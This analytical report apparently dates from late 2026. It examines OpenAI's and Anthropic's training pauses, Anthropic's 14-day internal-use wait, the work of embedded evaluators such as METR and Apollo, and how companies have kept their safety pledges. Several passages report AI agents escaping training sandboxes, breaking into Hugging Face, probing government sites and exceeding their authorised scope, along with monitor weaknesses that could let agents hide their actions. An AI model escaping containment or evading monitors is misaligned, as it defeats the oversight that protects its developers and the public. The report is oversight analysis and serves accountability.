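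The damage was slight, but OpenAI responded too slowly. Its monitoring detected the problem, but the automatic shutdown did not work, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. That is five times the half hour the August rule gave staff to rule out a false alarm.

OpenAI had argued that this training was safe, assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. On 25 September, the company announced that it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming.

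This was an unusually clear condition for ending a pause, but the pause's scope was less clear. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say which other models the pause affected, or whether it applied only to tools that could reach the internet. The article also quotes OpenAI as saying it would not resume training the model involved, but elsewhere describes the halt as lasting only until OpenAI fixed the flaw.

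News reports also differed on why OpenAI paused training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents a few hours earlier. But OpenAI's own explanation of the pause refers to the training run of 20 September.

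OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the incident and six days after it announced the wider pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company didn't tell the public until 22 days after training restarted, so for three weeks anyone who relied on its announcements would have thought that its most capable models might still be on hold.

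In that short time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, and they succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration, moved between systems meant to be separate, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they had found and barred internet access during training. It reported finding no route to the internet that an agent could trivially use while hiding its activity from the monitors.

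Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, had asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just patch the hole and restart as quickly as possible. Barring internet access goes further than patching one hole. But the agents' success shows that August's stricter controls had missed a good deal, and a second search may have missed something too.

On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

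OpenAI itself expects to have to "hit pause" again. That is probably realistic, since it has already paused twice in three months.

### Why shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not settle the internal risk

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, news outlets reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU, the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October and that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

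Cancelling a release protects customers and anyone their agents might harm, but it does less about the danger inside the company. A model that tends to exceed its instructions can do so in a research cluster as well as on a customer's computer, so OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring matter just as much after the cancellation. OpenAI also continued developing the series after shelving the release. By 1 December, the AI Security Institute had published test results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

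Withholding a release can make internal use more important, because only the company's own staff and testers can discover how its best model behaves for as long as the company keeps it to itself. Freedom Bunker reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates, that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more capable than anything they have sold. If so, the public has never used the models that most need restraint.

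### Anthropic's pauses in August

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, was its first announcement of this kind.

Together, the two steps covered tests involving outsiders and the developers' own training and testing, the two settings in which models had caused trouble that summer. The first step had drawbacks for safety as well as for the business, because a company learns less about what its models can do while it halts outside testing. But continuing to run attack exercises in environments that might not contain them would have been hard to defend after the July break-ins.

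Anthropic classified its environments by risk and decided for itself when to reopen them. The public learned that the company had paused something but could not judge whether it had paused the right things.

### The measures of 30 November

Amodei announced a longer list of measures on 30 November. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents them as first steps towards voluntarily following rules he wants Congress to impose on the whole industry. He still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he believes the technology has great benefits and can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

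Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which it found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Amodei, quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause has a different cause from the six-week training delay and will end under different conditions, although Johnson's article merges the two. The release pause has no end date. Existing models remain on sale, and because the pause applies to "general release", Anthropic could still give a new model to approved organisations, as it did with Mythos.

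This is the easiest of the November measures to check, because every customer will notice if a more capable Claude model goes on general sale. It will be harder to tell whether the classifiers have reached the required standard, because Anthropic sets the standard and runs most of the tests. Three weeks before the essay, the company released Fable 5.2 to everyone and described its safeguards as robust. The two positions are compatible if the unreleased models are considerably more capable, but they show how quickly safeguards can become inadequate.

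Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting how staff could use it while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Of all the measures, this one most directly addresses the gap left by customer restrictions, which don't limit the company's own use. It is also among the hardest to see from outside, because customers never had the model and would notice no difference.

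The company now assesses the risks before it trains a more powerful model, and its Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on the assessment. This improves the timing of one decision, because an assessment done only before release comes after the model has already spent months in training and testing.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that the delay was not caused by a security incident or a credible concern about one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wants time to protect the new model's weights and improve the model's alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research and development continues.

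This is a stronger precaution than monitoring, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. But it does not reduce the risk from models Anthropic already has.

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and security work. More than 100 others are to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). For its most sensitive models, Anthropic has begun to require computing clusters that few people can access. It is also reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data for anything that might teach a model bad behaviour.

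Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. It is reassuring that the company fixed them, but less reassuring that it had so many while guarding such valuable weights.

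Moving staff from capabilities work to safety may turn out to matter more than any of the pauses, because the team remains after a pause ends. Engineers who have moved are also no longer making the next model stronger. However, outsiders cannot easily tell how many of them will still be working on safety in a year.

### How much does six weeks slow anything down?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On those figures, the delay is about 12% to 23% of the American lead over China, a considerable amount for one company to give up voluntarily.

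The six-week delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which METR put at roughly double the earlier rate. Even if all improvement had stopped for those six weeks, which it did not, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. The delay therefore gives Anthropic's security and alignment teams some extra time but does not bring the overall pace back to what it was a year earlier.

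The delay also counts as restraint only if it is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. One critic on social media suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the slip as restraint.

There is some evidence against that. Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. The filing does not establish how much the delay cost, or whether Anthropic would have been ready in November anyway.

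Not all other developers have slowed down. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Its statement contained no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so it is hard to say what OpenAI would have to change now.

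### The 14-day wait

The newest restraint concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. Amodei wrote that current AI cannot do this but may be able to soon. Anthropic already uses Claude heavily in its research, and the faster that research goes, the less time people have to notice problems with a model before it helps build its successor.

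The trial works as follows:

1. Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier".
2. It does not use that model for 14 days in research meant to make future models more capable.
3. Once it has approved the model for internal use, staff can use it for safety, security and alignment work, even during the 14 days.
4. After that, the model can join capabilities research.

Amodei compares a waiting period to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction under control. The comparison is apt because the rule slows a loop without breaking it. The wait also gives human researchers a fixed time to study a new model's behaviour before relying on it. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is trying out less than a quarter of his proposed minimum.

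A two-week wait would probably slow development only slightly. The three versions of Fable came out roughly 10 to 12 weeks apart. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ends, but at that pace a new model would be unavailable for capabilities research for about a fifth or a sixth of the time until the next one. Researchers could keep using the previous model, so the company would lose only the new model's advantage over it during those two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would take up most or all of the interval, so each model could contribute very little to its immediate successor.

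Fourteen days may still be enough to catch an obvious problem, since OpenAI's staff discovered the Hugging Face intrusion in about a week. A subtler fault, such as a model behaving well only when it appears to be observed, could easily take longer to find. The trial also has no published test that the model must pass before the wait ends.

The exemption is reasonable, since the people trying to make a model safe need to use it. But safety work is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. Better tools for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, help researchers both check that it is honest and make it more capable. Much routine engineering, such as speeding up training software, also serves both purposes.

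Anthropic draws that boundary itself. Tech Trenches notes that the essay allows for an evaluator to judge what counts as safety work, but does not say that anyone checks the 14 days, records which jobs used the new model or publishes the record. Such a record would be fairly easy to keep, because a company that runs its models on its own computers can log every use. An outside evaluator could then compare the log with the date training ended.

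## Who checks that a company does what it promised?

A company's own employees are usually the first to check whether it keeps its safety promises. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main judgements, and OpenAI also leaves them to management. Insiders know the models best and can act on a problem the day they find it, but they work for a company that earns money by releasing models.

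Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, one of its seven co-founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He is also the company's chief architect. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts his holding at about 243 million shares, over 3.6% of Anthropic's Class A stock, before the stock market listing the company planned for November 2026. A founder can probably refuse a release more easily than a junior compliance officer, but McCandlish loses money if a delay lowers Anthropic's value. The company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which reduces that conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

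### What can the board and the trust stop?

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. When a decision relies heavily on the risk that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Most other decisions reach the directors only if they choose to intervene.

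A board can normally overrule or replace a chief executive, but this can be very hard in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable shares. Two of the three directors who had dismissed him then resigned.

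Anthropic tries to protect its directors from that kind of pressure through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single special share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. In 2023, they chose only one of five directors.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. A spokesperson said in 2023 that it "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", as TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported. The prospectus doesn't give it that power either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Unless a decision needed their approval, trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace them with people who would. This gives the trust a lot of influence over the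 company's direction, but it is a slow way to stop one model.

Anthropic's seven founders have a separate share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary investors therefore cannot force the company to put profit first or to be more careful.

The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so the company does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The trust is supposed to keep the board independent of commercial pressure, but here it has made it easier for a senior executive to influence who joins the board.

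### How can staff report a breach?

Many breaches would be visible only to employees. For example, an engineer might notice colleagues using a new model for capabilities research on the tenth day of Anthropic's 14-day wait.

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised a way for staff to report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised protection from retaliation and a route to members of the board for complaints about the officer's own conduct. Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

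These are good rules, but anonymity offers little protection if only four people knew about the problem. Internal reports also end up with executives or directors, who may decide that nothing is wrong. Besides any legal protection, employees need someone outside management to talk to, and outside evaluators working in the company's offices could fill that role.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to that of its own staff. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR.

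Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can examine this material and tell the public what they conclude.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams, according to CNA. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. The arrangement is the highest of three tiers the company is developing:

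| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Approval needed to publish? | What Anthropic may redact | Can the evaluator contest a redaction publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Yes | No announced limit, since Anthropic must approve publication | No such right announced |
| Second | More information than in the first tier | No | Some information; Anthropic has the right to require redactions | Yes |
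| Third (METR) | Almost what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No | Narrowly defined kinds of information | Yes, without revealing what Anthropic withheld |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report under the first tier's restrictions. The outside reviewer of some of the company's most dangerous subject matter therefore has the weakest right to publish. Some control is easier to justify here, because a careless report could help someone make a weapon. But requiring its approval also lets Anthropic withhold a conclusion that is merely embarrassing. The company said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

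Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, on testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

### Who controls what evaluators publish?

In September, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But in private, both companies were asking for strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed by 8 October, and a week later the company announced that METR could publish without its approval.

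Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, which is a rather limited denial. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

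The companies reasonably worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key to public models in one and probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive.

One proposed remedy was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. This might protect secrets, but with a manager listening, an engineer is unlikely to admit that colleagues skipped a safety test. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access.

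METR and Redwood Research found out how much evaluators depend on a company's cooperation when they went to OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

The two organisations stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. To their credit, they also acknowledged that a worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. A company can influence a report without a right of veto if the evaluator is afraid of not being invited back.

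### What has METR published about Anthropic?

By late November, METR's list of publications contained no report from the six-person team, though it did include several other reviews of Anthropic, some conducted under less generous terms.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument using only its internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The three reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

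METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, was much more thorough. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

This time, Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, telling METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see what is missing but cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

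McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could give other developers "a roadmap" and make the risks worse. He has a point, since a detailed public account of how to automate AI research would probably lead to more of it. But the same evidence would let outsiders judge how dangerous the acceleration is, and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hide it.

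Even with these redactions, the public learned things it could hardly have found out otherwise. The Indian Express notes that METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October. METR also published results that complicated its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

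McCandlish said this project began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The third-tier rules therefore have not had a public test yet. The first report from the six-person team should show how narrow Anthropic's "narrowly defined" redactions are.

### What have the other companies done?

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI instead gives each assessor material chosen for a particular assignment.

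Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training gave models an incentive to work secretly against their developers, whether strong tests can make them do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI is giving Apollo unreleased models, training data and monitoring records for this work.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

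This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also means that if an employee tells Apollo about a breach, the information may not be published unless there is other evidence. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

METR's main assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities, but only for that run and within the access OpenAI has agreed to give it. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.

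Goodfire, by contrast, will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well improve the models, but the public will learn less from it about whether OpenAI has kept its promises.

Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in the limited pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models of the time. xAI did not take part, although Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for embedded evaluators in September. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but none of them is known to have made an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic.

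### Can an assessor be independent of the company that picks it?

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies. It relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so it could probably keep operating without Anthropic's cooperation, though it would find the access harder to replace than the money.

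Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked in a public letter for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. These conditions address the right problem, but they would not prevent a company from choosing a more accommodating evaluator next time.

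The conflict of interest is more obvious at Faculty, because Anthropic pays Accenture for its work. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has its own reason to want customers to trust the technology.

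Some critics compare private AI auditors with accounting firms, whose clients choose and pay them, and argue that only government regulation would solve this conflict of interest. The comparison is fair, but AI evaluators also lack the agreed standards that let outsiders judge accountants' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, makes this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to audit and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

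If Cotra is right, the redactions do more damage than they would in an ordinary audit, where the methods are established and a reader can rely on an auditor who followed them. In an immature field, other researchers need to see the evidence to find out whether the method works.

### Six people and a mountain of records

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He welcomed the arrangement, but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, training records and incident reports. In his experience, auditors of large organisations find real problems in the areas they have time to examine.

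Anthropic's review of its hacking tests in July covered 141,000 runs. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 23,500 hours, or almost two years for six people working 40 hours a week. Anthropic would have released several more generations of models by then.

Evaluators can read a sample instead of everything, or use AI to pick out suspicious cases. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the autumn assessment, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. Using AI saves a lot of time, but an evaluator looking for misbehaviour by Claude should be careful about relying on Claude to find it.

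A small team can also accomplish a lot if it chooses its questions well. METR did its autumn assessment with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Earlier in the year, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Six people can probably investigate a few important claims thoroughly, but they cannot assure the public that Anthropic has kept all its promises.

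### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks. Both see the institution's records and talk to its staff over a long period, instead of reading a report the institution has prepared. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called METR's access "the best news I've seen all week" and exactly the kind of oversight people had asked for. The access is a big improvement. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work with AI companies as informal and said it had no formal arrangements that guaranteed access.

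The comparison is weaker on authority. American bank examiners work for public agencies and have a legal right to see a bank's records, and a bank cannot dismiss them because it dislikes their conclusions. Many banks pay fees towards the cost of their supervision, so industry funding need not destroy independence. It matters more that the fees are compulsory and that the bank does not choose the examiner. Large banks also have bigger teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures established over decades.

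METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings, while their reports are normally confidential. But bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. The terms Anthropic has announced give METR no comparable power over training or release, and OpenAI's assessors appear to lack it too.

Publication can still change what a company does. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report along the lines discussed in the update. But correcting a report is much easier for a company than delaying a product, and nobody has shown that an embedded evaluator could cause a delay.

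An evaluator who thinks a release is dangerous can warn the staff responsible, appeal to the board and then publish their objections. By then, customers may already be using the model. Anthropic could reduce this risk without waiting for a law, for example by promising to postpone a release if METR objects seriously in writing, until the board has voted on the objection. So far, it has promised that METR can publish its objections, but not that the board will consider them first.

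## Have the promises been kept?

Anyone checking whether AI companies have kept their promises has to rely mostly on what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this material to score 16 companies on the 2023 pledges: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

### Scoring the White House pledges

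The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses or runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them separately answered every question for every company. They agreed about three-quarters of the time and settled their disagreements with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

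The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. No company got full marks, although the first seven had signed 17 months before the cut-off.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. They are among the biggest AI developers and have the most to report, so the gap doesn't show that membership made them behave better. Early signatories also scored higher than later ones, and the researchers suspect this is because the pledges were already closer to the early signatories' ordinary business. The study cannot show how much signing changed any company's behavior.

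The scores varied much more between promises than the overall average suggests:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
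| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score overstates compliance because half the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any promise. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

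The study gives two average scores for protecting model weights because it lists Palantir among the companies with no points but gives it full marks in the detailed scores. The average is 17% with Palantir at zero and 23% with full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that satisfied the researchers.

That is worrying, but it is not evidence that ten companies left their weights unprotected, because a company with excellent but secret security would get the same zero as a company with none. The pledge did not require companies to describe their security, and too much detail would help thieves. Some of the signatories also build few models of their own.

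High scores also need caution. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. OpenAI ranked first for disclosure, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face a year and a half after the cut-off.

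### Other grades and documented lapses

For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has a panel of outside experts grade companies on their overall safety practices, whether or not the companies promised them. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for "existential safety", which includes having a credible plan to control AI far more capable than today's. Because the panel grades companies against what it thinks necessary, a company could keep every promise it has made and still get a poor grade.

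Late and missing reports are easier to judge. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its first model card, a shorter document similar to a system card. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August.

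None of these delays is known to have hurt anybody, but customers deciding whether to use a model on its first day cannot consult a report published weeks later. The excuses also show how a company can avoid a reporting promise without openly breaking it, by deciding that a release was an experiment or that a model was not advanced enough to count.

Anthropic has reported some lapses of its own. In October 2024, after a year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had:

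- finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline
- replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy without formally changing the policy
- left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of certain tests
- failed to design the tests in one area to show the safety margin that the policy required

Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk, which is believable for 2024 models. The company also deserves credit for disclosing it, since outsiders would probably never have found out. The third lapse is the most serious of the four, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

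Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. One of its reasons was that rushed tests are often bad. But if a company relaxes a requirement after missing it, its compliance record will improve even if its conduct stays the same.

In September 2026, OpenAI missed its own 30-minute deadline for dealing with an escaping agent, a clearer case of a company not doing what it said it would.

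Companies have also kept some demanding promises. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised in February and finished an internal study of how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. Both commitments were specific enough for the company to say plainly that it had met them.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The most important example is Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause. As far as is publicly known, the company has never had to act on that pledge.

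The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safeguards (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Many people took this as a firm commitment.

Anthropic's commitment had an exception from the start. According to GovAI, Anthropic could originally loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second edition, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under the same footnote, Anthropic would then also make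 the case for regulation to the American government.

Until Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but reserved the right to weaken them if rivals were careless. It now promises more modest safeguards and commits to strengthening them under certain conditions.

| | Before February 2026 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless a careless rival triggers the exception | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level is demonstrably careful |
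| Protecting weights against leading states | Promised for more dangerous future models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that can automate research | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks of misaligned AI to an acceptable level | Security, monitoring and testing projects, with reports on their progress |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later models, partly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific, non-binding goals |
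| Overall risk | No regular public assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The two new documents are substantial additions. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It must also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. System cards, by contrast, usually appear only when a company releases a model.

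The Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment and safeguards, and Anthropic publicly grades itself on them. It calls the goals "not hard commitments" but says it will try not to weaken one merely because it cannot meet it. Version 3.0 also calls for an outside reviewer to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, though the reviewer does not have to judge whether those procedures made anyone safer.

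### Kaplan's reasons and the critics' answer

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. The new policy says that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

The company also had a less obvious reason. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to find that it had not. With less at stake, the company can more easily be honest about the danger. This argument is sound but incomplete, because an honest warning is useful only if somebody acts on it.

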